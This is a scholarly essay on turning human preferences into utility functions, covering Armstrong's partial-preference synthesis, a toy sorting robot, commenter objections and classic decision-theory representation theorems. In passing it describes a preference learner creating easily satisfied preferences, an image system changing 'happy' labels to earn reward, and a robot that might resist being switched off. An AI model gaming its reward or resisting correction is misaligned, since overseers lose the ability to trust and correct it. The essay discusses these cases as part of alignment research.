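London and Mohseni prove that when both sides refine their values, zero-sum games typically become ones where both can gain. They say this also shows that refining values isn't just another way of gathering facts, since extra information can be harmful in games. The orange is a favourable example, however, because reflection would have left the same conflict if both people had discovered that they wanted only the seeds.

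The result gives Mara a reason to reflect on her values, but not a reason to take the pill. London and Mohseni distinguish refinement from experiences that transform a person, and their model applies only to agents who don't expect their existing rankings to change. Mara, however, wants a change in a known direction, from concerts to studying. The result is therefore compatible with the argument that an agent should keep its present utility function, because that function determines the expected values that make reflection worthwhile.

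### Can a utility function represent inner conflict?

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that utility functions are a poor definition of human values, partly because they don't capture inner conflict and higher-order preferences well. Besides Frankfurt's addict, Sotala describes a test in which a child points to one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get the one with two, even though they understand the rule. A utility function fitted to their behavior would imply that they prefer fewer treats, which they seem unlikely to agree with.

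The enlarged outcomes are a partial reply. They let us represent Mara's conflict as a single, consistent ranking of outcomes in which her evening and her feelings about it do or don't match. We can do the same for the addict in two ways. Perhaps he finds abstaining while craving so unpleasant that taking the drug is better, in which case he resembles Mara, and his choice maximises his utility. Or perhaps he ranks abstaining higher even while craving, and the craving overpowers him. The utility function then describes what he wants, but to explain what he does we would also need a planner that makes mistakes. We couldn't tell from his behaviour alone which account is correct.

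For the overpowered addict, the ranking inside the outcome puts taking the drug first, while his ranking of the outcomes puts abstaining first. The inner ranking therefore can't be a preference in Hausman's sense, which takes everything into account, and is more like a craving or an inclination. The children's case doesn't need enlarged outcomes, because they want more treats throughout but fail to point in the way that would get them.

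Other writers represent the conflict by giving a person more than one preference. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes people who alternate between several preferences, perhaps because they have several roles or goals, from people whose single preference develops over time. Both may or may not identify with what they find themselves wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1986 result by Steedman and Krause that no rule for combining several preferences into one can meet four plausible conditions and always produce a complete and transitive ranking. Even someone who ranks options consistently on each separate criterion may therefore be unable to combine those rankings consistently.

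In Isaac Levi's 1990 theory, as London and Mohseni describe it, a person who can't settle how to weigh her values doesn't have to arrive at a single ranking. She considers every possible weighting, keeps every option that at least one weighting allows, and uses second-order values to choose among the remaining options. If her second-order values also conflict, she repeats the procedure with higher-order values. Some of her choices may then fit no utility function. Unlike Frankfurt's second-order desires, Levi's second-order values help her choose between options and needn't be about her other values.

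Sotala also objects that a utility function leaves out the reasons behind preferences. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the space above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court limited this right. Sotala suggests that this did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. Somebody who knew that people preferred unlimited ownership, but not why, couldn't have worked out that the change was reasonable.

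Enlarging the outcomes doesn't answer this objection. Mara may want to enjoy studying because she wants a degree or because her parents would be proud of her, and she could assign the same utilities to all 39 outcomes in either case, so the utilities don't show which motive she has. But the motive matters. If her parents told her they would be just as proud of a musician, she would have a reason to stop wanting to enjoy studying only if her motive was their pride.

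## Armstrong's proposal to turn partial preferences into a utility function

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to turn the many small comparisons in one person's head into a single utility function. He starts from preferences that look like relations, with many gaps and contradictions, and ends with a function over whole histories of the world. His numerical example shows what information the conversion adds and what it overrides.

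### Comparisons inside a mental model

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations in a person's mental model that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. It has a weight that measures its strength.

Armstrong's first definition of a partial preference, in *Partial preferences and models* (March 2019), separates foreground from background. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home may think about how tired she is and who might see her (the foreground), but not about Sweden's GDP (the background). If she prefers to run, she considers running better for any background within a normal range. This is close to von Wright's "other things equal", with the added condition that the other things are normal.

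A comparison of two situations can't express "the more people smile, the better", which ranks a long series of worlds. In *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* (July 2019), Armstrong therefore let a partial preference be any preorder, but this turned out to allow far more kinds of structure than he needed. In *Toy model piece #4* (September 2019), he switched to a function that, unlike a utility function, maps worlds to worlds rather than to numbers. It takes a world and returns the same world with one change for the worse, such as one fewer person. Applying it repeatedly produces a chain of worlds from better to worse.

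Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because, as he and Mindermann had argued, behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they plan. He admits that counting the comparisons people make in these models as preferences is an assumption that the facts don't require.

A researcher or a machine discovers partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, because long ones can create preferences that the person didn't have before. A machine that also tries to satisfy the preferences it finds would have a reason to create ones that are easy to satisfy. Even a short question can set off a long chain of reasoning. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of the fire at Notre-Dame, where ten firefighters could save a relic but faced a 10% chance that all of them would die. Armstrong treats the answer to such a question as a composite of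 several partial preferences. He also gives less weight to answers about very unfamiliar situations, such as a world where plants are conscious.

### Why the output is a utility function

Armstrong wants the output to be a utility function, though he doesn't think that people have one. His reasons are that utility functions tend to be stable when an agent can modify itself and are easy to move from one agent or situation to another. He also expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather construct a stable result deliberately than let preferences change on their own until they settle.

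The argument about Mara's pill supports the claim about stability, but an agent with gaps in its preferences has less reason to refuse a change to them. If Mara can't rank dinner against the concert, she may not object to acquiring a preference between them, so her preferences could drift.

Portability is a weaker reason, because using a utility function in a new situation helps only if it is the right function and not just one of many that fit the old situation.

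The function takes as input a history of the world and of the person. The input includes histories because people have preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead, and it includes the person's states because people care about things like being an honourable friend. One commenter asked what these inputs would be in practice, including whether they cover the machine's internal state, and doubted that the work could progress without an answer. This seems a fair demand, since a function isn't fully specified until its inputs are.

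### Why adding the preferences up fails

Armstrong first planned to turn each partial preference into its own utility function and add the results. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, he shows why this doesn't work. Suppose someone has five partial preferences, each with weight 1: V over W, V over X, W over X, W over Y, and W over Z. Each preference assigns ½ to its better outcome, −½ to its worse outcome, and 0 to everything else.

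| Outcome | Sum of the five utilities | Armstrong's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2/3 |
| W | 1 | 0 |
| X | −1 | −2/3 |
| Y | −½ | −1 |
| Z | −½ | −1 |

V and W get the same total because W appears in more comparisons, even though the only direct comparison between them favours V. If the person also preferred W to some sixth outcome, W's total would exceed V's. Adding also counts some information twice. The preferences for V over W and W over X would, by themselves, put V ahead of X by 1. The preference for V over X follows from those two, but including it raises the gap to 2.

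The replacement treats each weight as a target for the gap between two utilities. Let w₁ be the weight of the first comparison and d₁ the utility of its better outcome minus the utility of its worse one, and so on for the others. Armstrong chooses the utilities that make

w₁(w₁ − d₁)² + w₂(w₂ − d₂)² + …

as small as possible. If one partial preference covers many pairs of worlds, he averages the squared errors over those pairs. The Hodge decomposition uses the same least-squares idea.

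In the example, V is now above W, and the gap between V and X is 4/3. This is a compromise between the gap of 1 implied by the direct comparison and the gap of 2 implied by the two steps through W together.

The weight appears twice in each term because it sets both how far apart the outcomes should be and how much an error in that comparison matters. Armstrong thinks these generally go together in people, but he accepts that they could differ in other agents.

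### A robot that sorts bleggs and rubes

*Full toy model for preference learning* (October 2019) applies this to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs, called bleggs, and red cubes, called rubes. The objects arrive on a conveyor belt, and the robot can put them in bins or on the floor. Sloppy training has left it with many overlapping preferences that don't quite agree. The robot also gives a different weight each time someone rephrases a question, so Armstrong records an average and a standard deviation for each comparison.

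| Comparison | Weight for a rube | Fitted gap | Weight for a blegg | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 20.92 | 17 | 17.21 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 10.46 | 9 | 8.60 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 10.46 | 9 | 8.60 |

The weights for rubes conflict, because the two steps through the floor add up to 24 but the direct comparison is only 20. To resolve this, we give the floor a utility of 0, the right bin x and the wrong bin −x. We then minimise

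20(20 − 2x)² + 2 × 12(12 − x)²,

which gives x = 10.46. A correctly sorted rube is therefore worth 10.46, and the same calculation makes a correctly sorted blegg worth 8.60.

The robot also has weak preferences about the belt. It dislikes an object moving one step to the right, towards the exit, and it would rather have a rube on the floor than on the belt. All its weights are 3 lower for bleggs, and no weight can be negative, so for bleggs the preference for the floor over the belt disappears. No remaining preference compares bleggs on the belt with bleggs anywhere else.

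### Filling the gaps

When no chain of comparisons connects two groups of outcomes, the formula doesn't determine one group's utilities relative to the other's. Armstrong gives every such group the same average utility. As a result, a blegg at the start of the belt has a positive value, although the robot doesn't prefer to leave it there. Armstrong himself calls these values odd.

When a commenter on *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong answered that we have no information that distinguishes the groups. A comment on *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* describes a more worrying case, in which someone prefers more social connection when everyone has food and shelter, and a good safety net when she lives in extreme poverty. These preferences concern separate groups of worlds, so under the rule the comfortable worlds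 are no better on average than the poor ones.

A single comparison between the groups would fix this example, and most people would readily make one. But some gaps may remain however many questions we ask. Mara preferred her concert with drinks and her dinner with dessert, but couldn't rank either concert against either dinner. If both preferences have a weight of 1, the rule gives ½ to each improved evening and −½ to each plain one. The function then ranks the concert with drinks above plain dinner, which Mara never did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility representations neglect the possibility that values are incommensurable, and this rule does so by giving the concerts and the dinners the same average utility.

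The fit can also reverse a comparison that the person did make. Suppose Mara prefers studying to dinner with a weight of 1, dinner to the concert with a weight of 10, and studying to the concert with a weight of 2. All three answers agree with one ranking: studying, dinner, concert. But if the concert has a utility of 0, the best-fitting utilities are about 4.8 for studying and 9.4 for dinner. The weights are inconsistent, and the closest fit reverses the weakest comparison, which is between studying and dinner. In *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, Armstrong had required the utilities to respect the order within a single partial preference, but the formula for combining several has no such condition.

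This makes the weights very important, and people may not report them accurately. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* points out that people have trouble using a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not know it. The commenter would prefer a model that learns about such errors from evidence other than survey answers.

### Meta-preferences as changes of weight

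Armstrong gives the robot two meta-preferences. One is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. The other is that its preferences about bleggs and rubes should mirror each other.

A meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of the preferences below it, by an amount that depends on its own weight, and Armstrong then refits the utilities. The preferences about the belt have such small weights that the first meta-preference reduces them to zero. This removes every term about the belt from the utility function, even though the penalties along the belt add up to more than the meta-preference's own weight.

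The second meta-preference moves the weights for the two kinds of object towards each other. If it has a weight of 1, the rube weights fall from 20 and 12 to 19 and 11, and the blegg weights rise from 17 and 9 to 18 and 10. A correctly sorted rube is then worth 9.84 and a blegg 9.22. With a weight of 1.5 or more, the two would be worth the same.

Since weights can't fall below zero, a meta-preference can remove a preference but can't reverse it. Mara's wish to prefer studying can therefore succeed only if she already has some preference for studying. Suppose she prefers the concert for the music with a weight of 5, and prefers studying for her degree with a weight of 3. The formula puts the concert ahead by 2. If her wish adds 3 to the weight of the degree, studying comes out ahead by 1. If she had no reason to study, the wish could at most remove her preference for the concert, leaving her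 indifferent. This seems to describe many real attempts at self-improvement, though it excludes people who want to acquire an entirely new taste.

Some meta-preferences concern the procedure itself. For example, a philosopher might want higher-order preferences to count for more, or the robot might want to give less weight to answers that vary a lot. Armstrong handles these separately because they change how preferences are combined, rather than which ones are included. He first combines these meta-preferences using the standard procedure, then applies the result to all lower-level preferences.

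For the robot, this means subtracting each comparison's standard deviation from its weight. The final utility function is a mixture of the resulting utility function and the one from the standard procedure. The proportions depend on the weight of the robot's meta-preference and on a default weight for the standard procedure. The designer has to choose this default because the robot's own preferences don't determine it. Ordinary meta-preferences don't need a default, since only their weights relative to other preferences matter.

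Armstrong excludes demands about the finished function, such as that it should be simple. He would have the designers check the function at the end against worries about the result that don't fit into the procedure, such as the fear of a world that looks wonderful but is secretly terrible.

### A second robot

*Full toy model for preference learning* adds a second robot that sorts objects in the same room. Before work starts, the first robot doesn't mind which of them does the sorting. Once they are working, it wants to achieve at least as much as the other robot, and it becomes indifferent again only after catching up. Its utility is roughly the lower of the two robots' totals. Armstrong calls this an identity preference, because it concerns the robot's own role as well as the state of the room.

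Armstrong remarks that his example doesn't need to distinguish reward functions from utility functions. That works for sorting, where each object contributes a separate amount. The distinction matters for identity preferences, which involve taking the lower of two totals. Skalse and Abate showed that no Markov reward can express that rule except in trivial cases, though a utility function over histories can.

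The two versions also conflict. The robot expected to be indifferent but is not. If it has a meta-preference for using its expected future preferences, the procedure can use the competitive version, even though the robot wrongly predicted what that meta-preference would lead to. The method can thus correct an agent's ignorance about itself.

### The right type of output?

One commenter on Armstrong's proposal agreed that we need some formal way to combine preferences, but doubted that utility functions are "the right type signature". The commenter's example was a corrigible robot, one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose a designer has a detector that takes a decision process as input and returns a score for corrigibility.

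A robot that maximises utility over states of the world can't use the detector directly. The designer needs one function that finds the decision process in a state of the world, and another that turns the detector's score into a utility. The robot then has to predict which state of the world each decision process would lead to. A robot with superhuman prediction might trace connections that the designer missed, but otherwise each extra conversion adds a chance of error.

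The commenter conceded that the detour might be unavoidable, because an agent may need a goal about the actual world to remain stable as it becomes more intelligent. But the detour can lose information. If nobody ever tries to switch a robot off, the outward history is the same whether or not the robot would have resisted. The history can distinguish these cases only if it includes the robot's program as well as its behaviour. Armstrong's histories already include the person's internal states, so he could extend them to include the machine's, but the commenter's detector would distinguish the cases without this extension.

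### Objects that nobody has asked about

Partial preferences come from familiar situations, but a utility function must assign a number to every history. Armstrong illustrates the problem by imagining purple cubes arriving on the belt. The robot could ignore them, treat them as rubes of lower value, or use two spare bins for objects that are partly like each kind. All three policies are consistent with the robot's stated preferences about bleggs and rubes.

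Armstrong originally suggested that standard machine learning could group similar partial preferences and extend them to all possible worlds. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that he values positive conscious experiences but can't tell which physical systems have them, a question that curve-fitting seems unlikely to answer. Dai thought that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that researchers might have to understand how this works before they could teach it to a machine.

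Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning wasn't ready for this, but said the difficulty lies in an earlier step, connecting the symbols in a person's head to things in the world. He proposed using the other ideas that people associate with each concept. For example, "natural" may mean little in a world full of new technology, but people who use the word often have in mind "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", which are easier to extend. This suggestion is useful for words that stand in for something else, but helps less with conscious experience, which many people value for its own sake. Armstrong was also unsure whether partial preferences need to become complete before he combines them.

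More generally, Armstrong was optimistic because a very intelligent system should be able to infer what people easily see. For example, a system that has learned that people dislike pain and that relationships sometimes cause it should also infer that people would still reject a life of total loneliness. A commenter objected that the system's intelligence can't improve a utility function produced by a separate procedure. Armstrong replied that the system would receive a definition of the ideal procedure and use its intelligence to approximate the result. The system would then avoid obvious blunders in applying the definition, but it would not correct a mistake in the definition itself.

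### Nothing to check the answer against

Charlie Steiner argued that the utility function exists in the AI system's model of the person, not inside the person. People are collections of atoms, and they have preferences only under some simplified description. Once a designer has chosen the description and the learning procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the system's answer against. Steiner thought the aim should be to model people as they want to be modelled.

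Armstrong largely accepted this, and said it was why he writes of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. In his less stark version, people have no consistent preferences, so the system looks for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

If Steiner is right, nobody can show that 10.46 is the true value of a sorted rube. We can still criticise a synthesis for overriding comparisons the person made firmly, or for giving answers she would reject on reflection. Those tests use her other preferences, including her meta-preferences, so they can rule out bad functions without narrowing the choice to one. Armstrong hopes that the many arbitrary choices in his procedure won't matter much, provided that every reasonable version avoids disaster.

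Steiner also doubted that researchers should design so many of the parts by hand. In image recognition, large models with plenty of computing power did better than systems built from hand-picked features, and he suspected the same would be true of learning values. He worried especially about meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. A large learned model might avoid some of these problems, but it would be harder to inspect, and another commenter pointed out that people might then be less willing to accept its conclusions about what they want.

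### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong later focused on the problem of the purple cubes. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he calls it model splintering when the concepts behind a goal stop working. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new situation. Sometimes the old concept has one clear successor, as energy did when physicists adopted relativity. Temperature has at least two successors, one in physics and one in the study of how hot things feel.

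His example for AI is a system that earns reward for images of happy people. In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". The system then learns to change the words, so it can produce an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it. Expressions and words were perfectly correlated in the training images, so those images don't determine which of them the reward was for. Armstrong and his colleagues at Aligned AI published a test in which a system has to detect that the two no longer match and produce several candidate reward functions, rather than a single one, at this stage.

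New data can show which candidates are worth considering. In a simpler task, each image has one handwritten digit above another, and in training the two digits always match. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a system could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of a zero. If the system is later given images with a zero above a one, it has a reason to separate the upper digit from the lower, but the new images don't show which one its designers cared about.

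Armstrong told AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value" for such methods to find, a view close to Steiner's. He concludes that no theory guarantees either success or failure. His encouraging example is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what the original writers meant.

He also left open whether a system should extend a person's everyday values first and then fit them to her meta-preferences, or extend the meta-preferences first and then adjust the everyday values to match. His 2019 proposal had fixed the order. The question didn't arise in the robot's small world because both kinds of preference were given in advance. Armstrong thinks researchers will have to find out by experiment which order works better and when each one fails.

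## Why the formalisms look alike

Armstrong's procedure, Bradley–Terry training and Afriat's method for purchases all start with comparisons and end with numbers, although the comparisons come from different sources. This likeness has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true. Theorems may make relations and functions interchangeable. Theorists may have picked their axioms to get that result. Different fields may have copied one another's notation. Evolution and training may also favour agents whose preferences have this form.

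### Savage's acts

Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Savage separated states of the world, which a person can't control, from outcomes, which she cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. If Mara goes to an open-air concert without a coat, her act assigns a pleasant evening to dry weather and a miserable one to rain.

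Suppose Mara can choose between a free dinner if it rains tomorrow and the same dinner if it stays dry. If she prefers the first, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage needed six axioms to turn this into a definition, on which a person thinks one event more likely than another if she would rather have a prize depend on it.

1. Her preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them doesn't depend on what that outcome is.
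3. She ranks outcomes the same way whichever state is actual.
4. Which event she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
5. She isn't indifferent between all acts.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so unlikely that putting any given outcome, however bad, into one of them wouldn't change her preference.

If Mara satisfies all six, she ranks acts by expected utility, using exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and scale.

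The theorem requires her to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, and some of these make no sense. If she likes lemonade only on hot days, the third axiom fails unless "lemonade on a hot day" is a separate outcome. But then one of the acts she must rank gives her "lemonade on a hot day" in a state where the day is cold. The second axiom makes sense only if her acts don't affect which state is actual. A smoker who is thinking of quitting can't treat "I live to 80" as a state, because smoking changes its probability. Later work has reduced the first problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2018) obtained essentially the same result while assuming only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state.

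### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

Richard Jeffrey avoided both problems by having people rank propositions, such as "it rains" or "I go out tonight". An act is then a proposition that the person can make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. Suppose that if Mara goes out, she will go either to dinner, which has a desirability of 1, or to a concert, which has a desirability of 2, and that dinner is three times as likely. Going out has a desirability of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. The smoker can now include his lifespan, because Jeffrey's theory allows its probability to depend on whether he quits.

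The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the matching theorem in the 1960s. It requires complete, transitive and continuous preferences, and propositions that we can always divide into more specific ones. It also requires two less familiar conditions, averaging and impartiality. Averaging means that if p and q can't both be true, "p or q" ranks between them, or level with both if they are equally good. Impartiality concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions, p and q, are also equally likely. We combine each with a third proposition r that is better or worse than both. If "p or r" is as good as "q or r" for one such r, the same must hold for every such r.

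Bolker's theorem determines the numbers much less precisely than Savage's does. Suppose Mara cares only about whether she passes an exam. These three descriptions of her give the same ranking of propositions.

| Chance of passing | Desirability of passing | Desirability of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3/4 | 2/3 | −2 |
| 1/4 | 2 | −2/3 |

In every row, the chance of passing times its desirability is 1/2, and the chance of failing times its desirability is −1/2. Moving from the first row to the second changes any desirability d to d/(1 + d/2), and moving from the first to the third changes it to d/(1 − d/2). Both formulas give larger results for larger d, so the order of the propositions stays the same. We therefore can't tell from Mara's preferences whether she expects to pass. Her preferences would determine her probabilities only if her desirabilities had neither an upper nor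 a lower limit.

This is a serious defect for economists who want to infer beliefs from choices. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right here, because we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on someone's preferences to determine her beliefs. Another objection is that Jeffrey's theory gives Mara probabilities for her own acts while she is still deciding what to do. Elliott argues in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that people can have such probabilities.

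### The theorems compared

| Theorem | What the person ranks | Main conditions | What comes out | How much freedom is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite options | options | complete, transitive | utility function | any increasing transformation |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | gambles with known probabilities | the same, plus independence and continuity | utility function | zero point and scale |
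| Savage | acts | six axioms | utility and probability functions | zero point and scale of utility; none for probability |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | propositions | complete, transitive, continuous, averaging, impartiality | desirability and probability functions | both can vary together |
| Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok | gambles, possibly with gaps | transitive, independence, stronger continuity | set of utility functions | different sets can give the same ranking |
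| Bowling and colleagues | gambles over histories | von Neumann and Morgenstern's, plus temporal γ-indifference | reward and discount for each step | scale of the reward |

The theorems make long lists of comparisons much shorter. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem reduces preferences over uncountably many gambles to one number per outcome. This is useful to anyone who has to store preferences or calculate with them, whatever the preferences are about. This usefulness explains much of the similarity between the formalisms without assuming anything about how minds work.

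### Every utility function at once

In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) constructs a single object from a preference relation and derives all the compatible utility functions from it. The construction starts with lists of counts, such as two dinners minus three concerts. S − D is the trade from dinner (D) to studying (S), and it is favourable if Mara considers studying at least as good as dinner. Any sum of favourable trades is also favourable. If favourable trades lead from one list to another and back, Aryal treats the two lists as equal. The result is the ledger group, in which we can add or subtract any two lists and compare some pairs.

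A utility function on options also gives every list a number. If studying, dinner and the concert have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, two dinners minus three concerts are worth 2 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 2. Suppose a utility function never gives a worse option a higher number than a better one. Aryal proves that each such function corresponds to exactly one map from the ledger group to the numbers that respects addition and order. The function may give equal numbers to options that Mara ranks strictly, so the function that gives every option zero also qualifies.

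For Mara's ranking of S over D over C, the favourable trades are m(S − D) + n(D − C), where m and n are non-negative whole numbers. The trade S − C, for example, has m = n = 1. But (S − D) − (D − C) isn't favourable, and neither is its reverse, because her ranking doesn't show which step is bigger.

To see which utility functions are compatible, let p = u(S) − u(D) and q = u(D) − u(C), and ignore the zero point.

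| What we know about Mara | Compatible values |
|---|---|
| S over D over C | p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 |
| S over both, D and C never compared | p ≥ 0 and p + q ≥ 0 |
| S over D, D and C tied | p ≥ 0 and q = 0 |
| S over D over C, and dinner as good as a 0.6 chance of S, otherwise C | p ≥ 0 and q = 1.5p |

On a graph with axes p and q, the first row fills a quarter of the plane, and the functions (2, 1, 0) and (100, 1, 0) are the points (1, 1) and (99, 1). In general such a region is a cone, because multiplying a compatible function by a positive number gives another compatible function. The cone is wider if Mara leaves a pair unranked, and it narrows when she tells us how she ranks that pair. Aryal suggests treating learning about preferences as this kind of narrowing. Complete preferences leave a single ray in Aryal's example, which uses bundles of two goods and allows only weighted sums. But Mara's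 complete ranking leaves a quarter of the plane, and only her answer about gambles reduces it to a ray on which all three options are ranked strictly.

A family of functions, one for each option, can represent any preorder. The function for option z gives 1 to everything at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity every function gives x at least as high a number as y. If x ≽ y fails, the function for y gives y a 1 and x a 0. So x ≽ y exactly when no function gives y a higher number than x. This works even for the lexicographic preference on a square, which no single function represents.

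Some of Aryal's remarks about difficult cases are mistaken. Aryal says that weighted sums with positive weights on both coordinates respect a lexicographic preference. With both weights equal to 1, (0.3, 0.1) scores 0.4 and (0.2, 0.9) scores 1.1, although the lexicographic preference ranks the first point higher. Aryal also says that strict cycles leave a residue in the group, which a second step removes. Under the paper's definitions, the options in a cycle become tied, so someone who prefers S to D, D to C and C to S looks indifferent among them, as with Bradley–Terry scores.

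The mathematical explanation is therefore correct, but any preorder has a family of utility functions, so we learn nothing about Mara from the fact that her preferences have one. We learn more from how small that family can be.

### Comparisons that come with a strength

Suppose Mara says she prefers studying to dinner by 2 and dinner to the concert by 1. A utility function with these gaps must put studying 3 above the concert, so if she says she prefers studying to the concert by only 2, no utility function fits all her answers. In general, a utility function that fits all the answers exists if and only if the strengths around every closed loop of comparisons add up to zero, counting a comparison as negative when we go through it backwards. To construct the function, we give one option the value 0 and add or subtract strengths as we move from option to option.

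If Mara's comparisons connect all the options, this determines everything except the zero point and the unit. If they don't, we need something like Armstrong's rule that every unconnected group has the same average. But that rule's results depend on how finely we divide the options. The rule gave ½ to both the concert with drinks and dinner with dessert, and −½ to their plain versions. If we now list the plain concert four times, once for each seating area, the concert with drinks rises to 0.8 and overtakes dinner with dessert, even though Mara has expressed no new preference between concerts and dinners.

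The strengths can be anything we can add and compare. For example, they could be pairs of numbers compared lexicographically, and utilities would then also be pairs. To get single numbers, we have to assume that no strength is infinitely greater than another. This assumption plays the same role as continuity does for gambles.

### Axioms chosen for their results

Jeffrey wrote of his impartiality axiom, "The axiom is there because we need it", and justified it by his prior belief in the result he wanted to prove. Savage's last two axioms play a similar role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Patrick Suppes's term "structural" for axioms that make a theorem possible rather than describe rational preferences. Fishburn's *Subjective Expected Utility* reviews about a dozen such theories up to 1980 and emphasises the tension between realistic decisions and structural axioms that simplify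 the mathematics.

We can test whether an axiom is structural by asking whether someone who maximises expected utility could violate it. Mara considers only two states, rain and no rain, and thinks them equally likely. She can't divide these into less likely events, so attaching a disastrous outcome to either one could reverse a slight preference between two acts. She therefore violates Savage's sixth axiom even if she maximises expected utility. By contrast, nobody who maximises expected utility can violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since their theorem shows that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they maximise expected utility.

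That doesn't make their axioms independent of the conclusion. If a set of axioms is equivalent to maximising expected utility, a theorist who wants that conclusion can work backwards from it to the axioms. Temporal γ-indifference looks like it was found this way, because it is close to the desired reward formula rewritten as an indifference between two gambles. But some of the axioms also have support that doesn't depend on the theorem. People found cyclic preferences odd before anyone used transitivity to derive a utility function, and the money-pump arguments, whatever their weaknesses, are meant to defend each axiom separately.

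### Starting from probability and utility

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) objects to using these theorems as the foundation of decision theory. We usually think that Mara has beliefs and desires and ought to choose accordingly. In the approach that Easwaran attributes to Savage and Jeffrey, her preferences come first, and her probabilities and utilities are whatever numbers fit them. "Choose the act with the highest expected utility" then can't be advice, because any numbers that don't fit her preferences aren't her probabilities and utilities.

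Easwaran adds that beliefs should aim at truth, and it is hard to see how inconsistent preferences bear on that aim. The axioms can also exclude difficult cases instead of resolving them. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. If the prizes are in units of utility, the expected utility is infinite. Versions of the usual axioms rule the game out by limiting utility, but they don't justify any particular limit.

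His alternative starts with probabilities and utilities and uses them to work out which preferences a person should have. If Mara should prefer act A to act B and be indifferent between B and C, she should prefer A to C. Suppose A is worth 5 to her if a fair coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, while C is worth 0 for heads and 4 for tails. Neither is better on both sides of the coin. Let B be C with its results swapped, so that B is worth 4 for heads and 0 for tails. A is better than B on both sides, so she should prefer A to B. If she should also be indifferent between B and C, she should prefer A to C.

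We can add further principles, and Easwaran checks that none of them reverses an earlier verdict. The resulting relation may have gaps, and it can include rankings that no real numbers represent. In his example, someone entering heaven chooses how happy to be on each of infinitely many days, with happiness measured in whole numbers. One sequence is better than another if it is higher on all but finitely many days. Given any list of sequences, we can construct a better one by making day n happier than each of the first n days in each of the first n sequences. A set of real numbers can have this property only if it has a highest member, and this ranking has no best sequence.

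If Easwaran is right, the preference relation resembles probabilities and utilities because we derived it from them. His theory also gives us a reason not to read too much into the fit between preferences and utilities when the utilities are defined as whatever fits. But it needs another account of where a person's probabilities and utilities come from, and economists turned to preferences because they had no good way to measure utility directly.

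### Borrowed notation

The history supports the view that the formalisms within decision theory have a common origin. In 1926, Frank Ramsey suggested measuring utilities with gambles, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later suggested the same. Ramsey also proposed axioms that yield both probabilities and utilities, though he gave no full proof. Savage derived probabilities from preferences, then used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to get utilities.

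In reinforcement learning, the documented borrowing came later. Ng and Russell were already inferring reward functions in 2000, and Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. When Pitis, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, and Bowling and colleagues derived rewards from preference axioms between 2019 and 2023, they were justifying a notation the field already used. Their work is evidence that the two traditions have merged, but not that rewards originally came from utility theory.

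Other parts of the history suggest that copying isn't the whole explanation. Von Wright built preference logic from principles about sentences, and logicians started from rankings of situations only later. The Hodge decomposition came from the study of flows. Copying can explain why so many authors write ≽ and u, but not why the theorems are true. Debreu's proof that the lexicographic square has no utility function would hold in any notation.

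### What selection favours

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposes looking for an agent's type signature by asking which agents would survive natural selection, training or competition for profit. A selection theorem shows what kind of agent such a process favours across a broad class of environments. For Wentworth, a type signature includes the agent's components, their inputs and outputs, and their relation to the physical system that implements them.

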